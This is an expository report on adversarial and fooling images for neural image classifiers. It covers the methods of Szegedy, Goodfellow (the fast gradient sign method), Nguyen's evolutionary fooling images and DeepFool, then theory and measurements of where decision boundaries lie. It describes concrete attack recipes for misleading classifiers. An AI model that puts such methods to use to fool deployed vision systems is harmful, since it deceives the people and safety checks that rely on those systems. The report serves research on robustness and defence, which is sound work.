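The number of classes also matters for networks, and the bugs show why. A third species, the Koozle, had the ideal form 11000, and some students learned Deegers and Koozles instead of Deegers and Lokads. For them the last three features were diagnostic and the first two were useless. Nobody learned all three species together, but if someone had, each of the five features would have helped to tell a Deeger from a Lokad or from a Koozle. A learner who cared only about sorting would then have had a reason to learn everything typical of a Deeger, except what all three species shared.

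## Adversarial and fooling images, and the first statements of the critique, 2013 to 2015

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the winning network included the right label in its first five guesses for about 85 percent of the test photographs, compared with about 74 percent for the runner-up. Error rates kept falling, and in February 2015 a Microsoft team reported 4.9 percent, slightly better than the 5.1 percent of a person who had practised the task. That summer, Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) said that neural networks had equalled or surpassed people at tasks such as discovering drugs and driving cars. Slate's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Recognize These Simple Images* (2015) said that computers were getting "truly, freakishly good" at identifying what they look at. But both articles were mainly about pictures that leading networks got absurdly wrong,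 such as a pattern of black and yellow bars that a network labelled a school bus with more than 99 percent confidence.

### Tiny changes that flip a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with images that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change δ that would make it give a different label of their choosing. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, for the same reason that nobody can compute the margin exactly. They therefore looked for a δ that minimises

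c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, target label)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss measures how far the network is from giving the target label, and c sets the penalty for large changes. The search works like training in reverse, since the weights stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the pixels.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described changes to images, too small for people to see, that made networks mislabel nearly every image tested. After such changes, the 2012 ImageNet network labelled a dog and several other things as ostriches. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, credits the paper with the first demonstration that invisible changes can fool deep learning. On handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about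 16 times as strong left 51 percent of the labels correct, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

The altered images also fooled other networks, more often when the changes were larger. Szegedy and his colleagues found such shared weaknesses even between networks that had no training images in common. They split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each half. When they made the smallest changes that fooled a network from the first half, a network from the second half misclassified 5.9 percent of the resulting images, compared with 2.4 percent for images altered by random noise of the same strength. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 43 percent for the altered images and 2.7 percent for random noise.

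Szegedy and his colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy small "pockets" of the input space. The pockets are so improbable that a test set almost never contains an image from one, but so densely packed, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, that nearly every test image is close to one. If so, the decision boundary would have to be extremely intricate.

A reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the paper in November 2014, and *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* records some more ordinary possible explanations for adversarial examples. Training only tests a network on the training images, which have large gaps around them. Nothing in training therefore rewards the network for giving the same answer to an image and its close neighbours, and a network that fails to do so is still doing what its designers asked. One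 participant, David Choi, wondered whether the problem would arise for any classifier in a space with very many dimensions. Most of the volume of any region in such a space is close to its surface, so most points may be near some boundary whatever the classifier has learned. If that were the whole explanation, adversarial examples would reveal little about whether a network models concepts. The notes also raise the question of what such images would be like for people, and Google DeepMind (2024) later reported that images altered to mislead a network influence human judgements too.

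### How small changes add up

A year after the first paper, Szegedy had abandoned the pocket explanation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, meaning that their scores change at a nearly constant rate as the input moves in a given direction. Most researchers who had thought about the problem blamed deep networks' high non-linearity instead.

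The argument is easiest to follow for a classifier that is entirely linear. Take the greyscale pictures of 50 by 50 pixels from the start of this report, and give each of the 2,500 pixels a weight of either +1 or −1. Suppose that a photograph of a leopard gets log-odds of 8 for leopard against lion, and so a leopard probability of 0.9997. Now change every pixel by ε = 1/255, which is one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital picture. Darken the pixels with positive weights and lighten those with negative weights. Each pixel then lowers the log-odds by 1/255, and with n pixels and an average weight of size m the total is

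ε · m · n = (1/255) × 1 × 2,500 ≈ 9.8

The log-odds fall from 8 to −1.8, and the probability of leopard falls to 0.14, although no pixel has changed by more than one step. If each pixel were darkened or lightened at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the log-odds would typically move by about ε · m · √n, or 0.2. Noise therefore does much less damage than the adversarial change, in which the change to every pixel lowers the score. Cancelling also explains how the original score could be as low as 8 with so many weights, because in an ordinary photograph the pixels that raise the score largely offset those that lower it.

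The two-cat classifier had only two inputs, with weights of 4 and zero, so flipping a label took a large change. High dimension therefore supplies part of the premise missing from the argument about tiny changes, but not all of it. If we split each pixel of the photograph into four, each with the same brightness and a quarter of the weight, n is four times as large and m is a quarter as large, so their product stays the same. Whether a tiny change can flip a label depends on the total size of the weights compared with the scores that real photographs get. The linearity argument shows what follows when that total is large, but it doesn't fully explain why training on photographs makes it large.

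Deep networks are not linear overall. However, they consist mostly of parts such as the relu function, which is straight except for one bend, because such parts make training easier. Goodfellow and his colleagues therefore guessed that a change designed for a linear model would work on deep networks too. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost that training tries to reduce, for a network with weights θ, an input x and its correct label y. Their *fast gradient sign method* adds

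δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that makes the network's answer worse. This takes a single backward pass instead of a long search. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After the method changed each pixel by about one brightness step, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

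The next table gives results for several classifiers trained on MNIST digits and one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The digit experiments used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full range, so the changes are visible, but people can still read the digits. The noise columns come from a separate test on inputs made entirely of random pixels. Goodfellow and his colleagues counted an error in that test if the classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

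| Classifier | Errors on adversarial images | Average confidence in those errors | Errors on pure noise | Average confidence in those errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, digits | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Deep network, digits | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Radial basis function network, digits | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | none |

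The first row shows that adversarial images can fool linear models as well as deep networks. A linear model trained to separate 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary digits and 99 percent of the adversarial versions.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued directly against the theory of pockets. They moved a digit along the adversarial direction in small steps and recorded the scores for all ten classes. The scores rose and fell along nearly straight lines, and once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range. Since the direction is what matters, a change that fools one network should also fool others whose weights point roughly the same way. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier. When a deep network and a linear one both misclassified an image designed to fool the deep one, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent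 of the time. This result is consistent with the proposal, but they acknowledged that the proposal does not explain every shared mistake.

In its best-known sentence, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes modern classifiers as "a Potemkin village" that works well on naturally occurring data but proves fake at points that are improbable in that data, and concludes that they do not learn the true concepts behind the labels. This goes further than the paper's experiments, which show that a classifier can be accurate on a test set and still depend strongly on patterns that no person would use. If the cause is near-linearity, the failure comes from the way engineers build networks as well as from the task they train them on. The paper also calls the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided", because a deep network can at least represent a function that resists adversarial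 changes to its input, and a linear one can't. Training a larger version of the paper's digit network on adversarial examples reduced its error rate on them to 17.9 percent, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4 percent.

### Images evolved to score highly

Nguyen and Jeff Clune were then at the University of Wyoming, and Jason Yosinski was at Cornell. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that people could not recognise but that a network would label with high confidence. Szegedy's group had looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, whereas the images in this search did not have to stay close to any photograph.

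They used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves candidates by random variation and selection. For each class, it kept the image to which the network had so far given the highest probability. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered a copy slightly and ran the copy through the network. If the network gave the copy a higher probability for any class than it had given that class's stored image, the copy replaced that image.

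Nguyen and his colleagues tried two ways of encoding images. In the pixel encoding, the algorithm started with random pixel values and changed them individually. In the pattern encoding, it changed a small formula that computed a pixel's colour from its position. Such formulas tend to produce symmetry and repetition. People on the website Picbreeder had used the same encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the researchers had hoped their algorithm would also produce recognisable objects.

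Within 50 generations, the pixel encoding produced images for every digit that a network trained on MNIST labelled as that digit with at least 99.99 percent confidence. These images looked like static. The pattern encoding reached the same confidence in only a few generations, with images of bars and strokes that were no more legible. Some features recurred from run to run, such as vertical bars in images labelled 1 and a low horizontal bar in images labelled 2.

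The ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the pixel encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59 percent across the classes, though it passed 99 percent for 45 of them. The pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. The network's median confidence on real photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7 percent, so a user could not tell from its confidence which images showed the object.

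Dogs and cats were an exception. ImageNet has many breeds of them, and it was hard to evolve images that scored highly for any one breed. Nguyen and his colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be right. The network had seen more images of these animals, so it may have overfitted them less. Also, an image that scores highly for one kind of spaniel is likely to score highly for another, so the softmax divides the probability between them. The second explanation fits the examples of the spotted sofa and the invented bugs, where additional classes made features useful that a learner could otherwise ignore.

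Many of the images fooled more than one network. When the researchers evolved patterns on one ImageNet network and tested them on another with the same design but different starting weights, the two gave the same label about 64 percent of the time. Both gave at least 99 percent confidence in only about 6 percent of cases. Between networks of different design, agreement fell to around 20 percent, still far more than the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Nautilus reports a more casual check by Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious. He pointed a phone app at a printed pattern of wavy lines that Clune's network had labelled a starfish, and the app gave the same label despite the different angle and lighting.

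Nguyen and his colleagues tested whether training a network on fooling images would protect it against new ones. They added an eleventh class to the ten digits, filled it with fooling images, retrained the network and evolved new images against it. They repeated this until they had trained fifteen networks. Median confidence in the new images dropped to 72.5 percent for the fourth network but was back at 99.15 percent for the fifteenth, even though about a quarter of the training set was fooling images by then.

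On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has, cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of pictures that the pattern encoding produces, whether or not they showed an object. Retraining thus added another boundary between two kinds of image, which helped against one method of attack but did not teach the network what a starfish is. Goodfellow and colleagues got a similarly narrow result from training against noise. Their digit network learned to reject every sample of pure noise, but a single fast-gradient step applied to the noise could still fool it.

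### The region hypothesis and its proposed remedy

Nguyen and colleagues thought that the difference between discriminative and generative classifiers best explained their results. They argued that the region a discriminative classifier allocates to a class may be far larger than the area that examples of the class occupy. An image in that region, far from every boundary, can then get a very high probability without resembling any member of the class.

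The first part of this hypothesis is hard to dispute. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has 473,480 digits. A classifier without an option to reject must divide all of them among its 1,000 classes, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 examples of each. Any such classifier, even one that models every class perfectly, will have enormous regions. The hypothesis is a real criticism because of its second part, that confidence stays high in parts of the region where there are no examples.

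Goodfellow's noise test is better evidence for this than the evolved images. An evolutionary search can find high-confidence images even if they are very rare, so its success is weak evidence of how much of a region they fill. The noise test used random inputs without any search, and the digit network gave some class a probability above 0.5 for 98 percent of them. Those inputs were spread unevenly over the regions, with 45.3 percent labelled as 5s and none as 8s.

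In a 2017 interview, Clune said that training teaches networks "to draw lines between clusters of data" rather than to model deeply what it is to be a leopard or a lion. The reporter illustrated this with a lion that had grotesquely exaggerated features, such as gigantic paws and a blazing mane. A classifier that checks only which side of the line an image falls on would still label this creature a lion, and a very clear case of one. The leopard equivalent is the animal with a spottedness of 10 in the two-cat example.

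As a remedy, Nguyen and his colleagues proposed in 2014 using a generative classifier and discounting its confidence whenever p(x), the overall probability of the image, is low. They could not try this because the generative models of the time did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's. In the interview, Clune suggested a simpler aim, which was to build classifiers that more readily signal when they can't identify something.

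Two results in Goodfellow's paper complicate the diagnosis. The first is that a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that misclassified only 0.88 percent of ordinary digits, misclassified 97.5 percent of adversarial ones. Modelling the data is therefore not enough by itself to prevent errors on slightly altered images. But this did not test the proposed remedy, because nobody checked whether the model's p(x) was low for those digits. Researchers began to test generative classifiers thoroughly only around 2018.

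The last row of the table shows the other result, for a radial basis function (RBF) network. This network measures how close an input is to a stored pattern, and its output falls towards zero as the distance grows. Like the others, it is a discriminative model, but it never gave any digit a probability above 0.5 on noise, and when adversarial changes fooled it, its confidence was close to zero. Training on labels therefore does not inevitably produce high confidence far from the data, because the shape of the functions inside the network matters too. RBF networks generalise poorly, however, because shifting a digit can move it far from the stored pattern. The researchers also failed to train deep versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data.

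### The leopard-print sofa

In 2015 Khurshudov tested a different suspicion, that a network might treat a leopard as a shapeless piece of texture. He gave several recognisers an ordinary photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover. CaffeNet, a freely available network similar to the 2012 winner, returned "class 290", which is the jaguar in the usual ImageNet numbering. He also tried the commercial service Clarifai and Stephen Wolfram's ImageIdentify. For ImageIdentify he rotated the photograph 90 degrees, which he admitted was cheating a bit, though he argued that such a simple change should not alter the answer so radically. He reports that Microsoft's and Google's services did not recognise the rotated sofa either.

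Khurshudov argues that networks mistake spotted sofas for leopards because relying on spots works well in training. A leopard's outline changes as it crouches, stretches, climbs or turns its back, but its spots are visible in nearly every pose. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, scans the whole picture with small filters that respond to local patterns, so adding up matches for spots is an easy way to recognise a leopard in any position. Spots also help to distinguish leopards from jaguars and cheetahs. Spotted sofas are so rare in the training data that misclassifying them barely raises the training error. Khurshudov accepts that adding enough of them would fix this case, but he expects there will always be another object with an unexpected pattern. He concludes that recognition needs to take account of an object's structure, such as a leopard's paws, face and tail.

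One picture tested on a few services isn't enough to establish that explanation. He did not show the recognisers the same sofa with a plain cover, a leopard with its spots removed, or other spotted objects. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much the spots contributed or how often such mistakes happen. The rotation also counts against the simplest version of his account, in which the recogniser used only the spots. Turning a sofa on its side leaves its print as spotted as before, so such a recogniser should give the same answer in both orientations. If ImageIdentify recognised the sofa when it was upright, as his remark implies, it was using something about the sofa's shape or orientation.

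### Large regions and shallow features

Giving too much space to each class and using superficial features are separate faults in a classifier, though they are easily confused. The RBF network is highly confident only near the patterns it has stored, but it just compares pixels, which are about as superficial as features get. A network could also have detectors for jaws, paws and tails and still grow more confident as more paws were added to an image.

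By 2015 there was good evidence that confident labels extend far beyond the training data, at least in the networks that researchers had examined. Networks for small images gave confident labels to random noise, and ImageNet networks gave them to evolved patterns. There was weaker evidence about how far each region extends and whether discriminative training was the main reason. Most pixel-encoded images scored low on ImageNet, which suggests that a thousand classes, or a larger and more varied training set, gave some protection against static. In 2016 researchers began to measure directly where boundaries lie.

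The evidence that networks relied on shallow features was more suggestive than conclusive. Evolved images often contained a recognisable fragment of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from such images, the network's confidence fell slightly in many cases, so the extra copies had raised it. They reasoned that a network that had learned the overall structure of objects should be less confident about an image with many repeated rows of buttons, and concluded that networks tend to learn local parts instead.

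That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the softmax only compares classes. An image of repeated buttons looks little like a remote control, but even less like a baseball. A network that did represent overall structure might still label it a remote control because those parts were present, even though no class fitted. An image that belongs to no class can therefore make features look shallower than they are. The experiment shows that buttons can be enough for the label when everything else is missing, but not that the network ignores a remote control's shape when it is visible.

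Khurshudov's sofa picture avoids this difficulty, at least for CaffeNet, because ImageNet has a class for studio couches. The network had an appropriate label available and still chose a big cat, so his remark that a classifier always has to pick the closest category can't explain the error. The boundary between cats and couches was in the wrong place for that picture. The picture is therefore better evidence about features than about oversized regions, though it is a single informal trial.

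The invisible changes that Szegedy's group found don't fit either complaint neatly. They barely move the image, so they don't depend on remote parts of a region, and they don't alter the visible texture of a dog or a panda. They show that a network's scores can change very sharply with small changes in some directions, and that the network responds to patterns people don't notice. Researchers needed to put texture and shape in conflict in many images, and compare networks' answers with people's, to find out whether networks rely more on texture than on shape. They began to publish such experiments in 2018.

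## Measurements of where the boundary lies, 2016 to 2026

By 2015, most of what researchers knew about decision boundaries came from collections of images that fooled networks. Over the next decade, they measured how far the boundaries lie from ordinary images, in how many directions the boundaries are close, and how sharply they bend. Researchers also proved theorems about parts of the input space too large to sample. Some of this work offers a reason, missing from the critics' argument, why a classifier that has learned only to separate classes should place its boundaries so close to ordinary images.

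### Computing the distance

For a linear classifier, dividing the gap between two scores by its slope gives the exact margin, because the slope is the same everywhere. If the gap is F(x) = w · x + b, the distance from x to the boundary is

|F(x)| / ‖w‖

With more than two classes, one computes this distance for each rival class and takes the smallest.

In a deep network the slope changes from place to place, so a single calculation can be badly wrong. In 2016 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard published DeepFool, an algorithm that repeats the linear calculation as it moves:

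1. At the current point, compute the gap between the original label's score and every other class's score, and the gradient of each gap.
2. Pretend that these gradients stay constant, and find the class whose boundary would then be nearest.
3. Move straight to the place where that boundary would be.
4. If the label has not changed, start again from the new point.

For example, if the boundary is a circle of radius 2 and the gap at a distance r from its centre is r² − 4, an input at r = 5 is 3 units from the boundary. Its gap is 21 and the slope is 10, so the first step is 2.1 units long. At r = 2.9 the gap is 4.41 and the slope is 5.8, so the second step is 0.76. The third step is 0.14, which brings the total to 2.995. The first step alone would underestimate the distance by 30 percent. DeepFool then lengthens the total change slightly to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

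If a classifier gives an altered image a new label, the boundary is no farther from the original image than the altered one is. There may be a nearer crossing in a direction the algorithm missed, so distances measured this way are upper bounds on the true distance.

### Tilted boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to small effects adding up over many pixels. Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed this explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, more than 50 times as many pixels. A linear support vector machine still misclassified 2.7 percent of the digits, and the changes that fooled it looked no smaller than before.

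They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier's weights were near zero on the left half and roughly equal on the right. Moving an image to the boundary therefore turned its right half grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes.

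Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. If a boundary tilts along a direction in which the images barely vary, it can come very close to them while almost every image keeps its label.

The lions and leopards show how. Keep their spottedness as it was, but suppose that body shape, x₂, now has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Compare two score gaps for leopard against lion:

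4x₁ − 8 and 4x₁ + 12x₂ − 8

Both misclassify about 2.28 percent of the animals, and both give a typical leopard a gap of 8. But the slope of the second is √(4² + 12²), or about 12.65, so the leopard's margin falls from 2 to 0.63. The nearest point on the boundary moves from (2, 0), halfway to a typical lion, to (3.8, −0.6), an animal almost as spotted as a typical leopard but with a body shape 60 standard deviations from the average. No test set would contain such an animal, so test accuracy would not reveal the problem. If body shape varied even less, its weight could be larger and the margin arbitrarily small.

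The tilted classifier uses body shape, which the upright one ignored, but it has not learned that leopards have a cat's body. It gives the spotted sofa at (4, 10) a gap of 128, 16 times as large as a leopard's.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the averages of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, the margin of an average member is half the distance between them multiplied by the cosine of this angle. In the example, half the distance is 2 and the angle is 71.6 degrees, so the margin is 0.63. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation a thousand times smaller in the tilting direction than in the other direction, they calculate that turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 percent of the labels.

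Training produces such a tilt partly because the tilt helps to fit exceptional examples. A lion with a spottedness of 2.02 falls on the wrong side of the upright boundary, but the tilted boundary classifies it correctly if its body shape happens to measure −0.01. An algorithm designed to classify every training example correctly can use many such coincidences. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, discourages this.

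Tanay and Griffin tested this by replacing 5 percent of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get an error rate below 2.5 percent on new images. With regularisation, a support vector machine's boundary stayed almost upright. Without it, the machine fitted all the training images, but its boundary tilted strongly and barely perceptible changes that looked like noise could fool it. On images of the digits 3 and 7, reducing the regularisation in steps raised the angle of tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees. At 83 degrees, the average digit would be about an eighth as far from the boundary as it would be with no tilt.

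This explanation of small margins fits the critics' argument rather well. The training examples determine what separates the classes but leave the boundary almost free to tilt in directions where the examples hardly vary, and a training algorithm may tilt it a long way. But a classifier can learn to separate classes without tilting much, as the regularised classifiers did. The theory also covers only flat boundaries, and the strongest tilts on digits came with overfitting, which raised the error rate on new digits. Deep networks have adversarial examples even when they classify new images very accurately, so this simple kind of overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

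### Confidence that grows with distance

The two-cat classifier had a straight boundary, so it was most confident about animals far beyond any real leopard. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks behave in much the same way far enough from the data, however intricate their boundaries are near it.

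The proof relies on the fact that a relu function is straight on either side of its single bend. Once we know which neurons in a network are on and which are off, each score is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within a region, the score of class i is

fᵢ(x) = vᵢ · x + aᵢ

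Now pick an input x and travel outwards from the origin through the points αx, with α growing from 0. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The path therefore can't leave a region and return to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one and stay there for ever. In that last region, the gap between classes k and j is

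fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

Let k be the class with the largest vₖ · x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem allows exceptions where two classes tie for the largest vₖ · x. These ties affect a negligible share of directions if no two classes have identical weights in any region. For the two small networks that solved the XOR problem, we can treat the output minus 0.5 as the log-odds for class 1. The network g computes |x₁ − x₂|, so its log-odds are 8.5 at (5, −4) and 89.5 at (50, −40), and they stay constant only along the line x₁ = x₂. The network h breaks the condition because both its hidden neurons are off wherever x₁ + x₂ is negative, so its confidence never grows there. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would break the condition.

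A second theorem in the same paper confirms what Goodfellow's noise test had suggested about radial basis function networks. In the version Hein and colleagues analyse, the scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from the data, all the bumps fade towards zero, so the scores become equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K.

The theorem about relu networks does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network gave some class a probability of 99.9 percent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the allowed range, but after the researchers moved those values back into it, the networks were still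 more than 95 percent confident on nearly all of these images.

They also tried to fix the problem by training a second network to give all classes equal probability on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence as much as possible. The table gives the average confidence of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, so the lowest possible value is 10 percent.

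| Images | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

The extra training did not reduce accuracy, so networks trained on labels can learn to have low confidence on noise. It also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which the network had not been trained on. But it made no difference on CIFAR-100, a companion set whose hundred classes include lions and leopards. The first of the four tests for modelling a concept is to reject things that don't belong, and on this evidence the hard cases are photographs of other real things. A leopard is closer than noise to CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, so measuring confidence far from the training data reveals little about how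 the network would classify a leopard.

### A limit on every classifier

If small margins were unavoidable for any classifier, they would not be evidence of how networks learn. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives an upper limit on margins that holds for every classifier and depends only on assumptions about how the images are generated.

They assume that a generator produces each image from a list of d random numbers, z, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. They also assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class contains more than half of the images, then the share of images that a change of size η or less can push into another class is at least

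1 − √(π/2) · exp(−½(η/L)²)

For η = 2L, this comes to 83 percent. If we choose units so that a typical image is as long as a typical z, both have a length of about √d. With d = 10,000 and L = 1, a change of about 2 percent of the image's length could then relabel at least 83 percent of images.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution. Of all the ways to divide a normally distributed cloud of points into two halves, a flat cut through the centre leaves the fewest points near the border. Even then, 95 percent of the points lie within 2 units of the cut, because only one of the d coordinates affects the distance to it. When d is 10,000, a typical point is about 100 units from the centre, so nearly all the points are much closer to the border than to the centre. Dividing the cloud into more classes puts even more points near a border.

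The theorem covers any rule for labelling images, including a person's judgement. If its assumptions held for natural images with a very large d and a small L, most photographs could be changed very slightly so that people mistook them for something else. People don't seem to be that easily fooled. Google DeepMind found that adversarial changes slightly influence people's choices, but this effect is much weaker than the flipped labels in the theorem. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision does withstand small changes, no smooth generator with very many dimensions can describe natural images. They add that their bound concerns the size of a change in pixels, and that people might notice a change that is small by this measure.

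A more direct reason to doubt the assumptions is that real categories may be more separate than they imply. A smooth generator has to pass through intermediate animals on the way from a leopard to a lion, and a single normal distribution puts most of its points near any boundary that cuts it in half. In the original two-cat example, lions and leopards form two clusters, so only about 16 percent of the animals are within 1 unit of the boundary. If the animals formed a single normal distribution with the same spread as each cluster, and the boundary cut it in half, 68 percent would be.

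The measured values are also well below the limit. Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with d = 100 and estimated their smoothness. The table shows the size of change that is enough to relabel the most vulnerable quarter of images, as a percentage of an image's typical length. The third column includes only changes that result in an image the generator could produce, while the fourth allows any change to the pixels.

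| Classifier | Upper limit for any classifier | Realistic changes only | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, LeNet (2 layers) | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| House numbers, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

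On CIFAR-10, the theorem's limit is 500 times the change that fooled an ordinary Wide ResNet. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns to label altered images correctly, reduced the ratio to 50. So the theorem doesn't explain why networks are as fragile as they are, or show that they have to be. The limit may be too high, however, because Fawzi and colleagues think their smoothness estimate is conservative.

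### Why a robust boundary may be more complicated

The difference between the last two columns points to a fault in the networks. Their boundaries are often much closer to an image than the nearest realistic image with another label is. Fawzi and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule to prove that this fault is avoidable. They start with any classifier and build a new one that finds the realistic image closest to its input and returns the original classifier's label for that image. The two classifiers agree on every realistic image. But to change the new classifier's label, a realistic image must be altered until it is at least as close to a realistic image with a different label as it is to its starting point, which means moving it at least half the distance between the two images.

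The new classifier's margin for arbitrary changes is thus at least half its margin for realistic changes. The ratio was about one eighth for the two-layer LeNet and about one thirtieth for the ordinary Wide ResNet. The boundaries of these two networks are closer to real images than they need to be to label those images correctly.

The XOR problem shows what it can cost to move a boundary away. Both h and g use two hidden neurons and leave every training point about 0.35 units from a boundary. Labelling each input like its nearest training point produces a cross instead, formed by the lines x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, and every training point is then 0.5 units away. That is the largest margin possible, because points of different classes are only 1 unit apart. A relu network can draw this cross by assigning class 1 whenever

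relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂) > 0

which takes four hidden neurons. A network that only has to label four points correctly has no reason to use the extra two.

On this account, ordinary networks have simpler boundaries than robustness needs. Fawzi and colleagues see a sign of this in the house-number results, where the ratio of the two margins approached one half as the networks became more complex. On CIFAR-10, however, the Wide ResNet made fewer errors than VGG but had a worse ratio, and adversarial training improved that ratio to about one quarter without changing the type of network. The capacity for a complicated boundary may be necessary for robustness, but training must also lead the network to form one.

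### Fifty directions at once

A single adversarial example shows one place where the boundary is near an image, but not whether the network is weak in a few directions around that image or in many. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, investigated this with 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all their networks labelled correctly. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

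For each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the smallest change that altered the label. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. Every altered image had to keep its pixel values within the valid range. Some earlier studies had chosen perpendicular directions first and cut off invalid pixel values afterwards, which changes the angles. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one such procedure on 100 images of digits, no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular.

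One study compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. The reported accuracies imply that a change of a given length relabelled the following numbers of images out of 100.

| Length of change | Ordinary, closest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
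| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image, moves each pixel value by little more than one brightness step. For the ordinary network, a change of that length in the tenth direction was enough to reach the decision boundary for 89 of the images. Its altered images began to look noticeably different only after the fiftieth direction, compared with about the twentieth for the adversarially trained network.

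Paiton and colleagues also tested whether the boundary was close between the 50 directions as well as along them. For each image, they picked 100 random combinations of the directions and searched along each one for the boundary. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions, and most of the growth came with the first few. Occasionally the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either. They conclude that boundaries stay close to ordinary images throughout large continuous subspaces. A Wide ResNet gave similar results.

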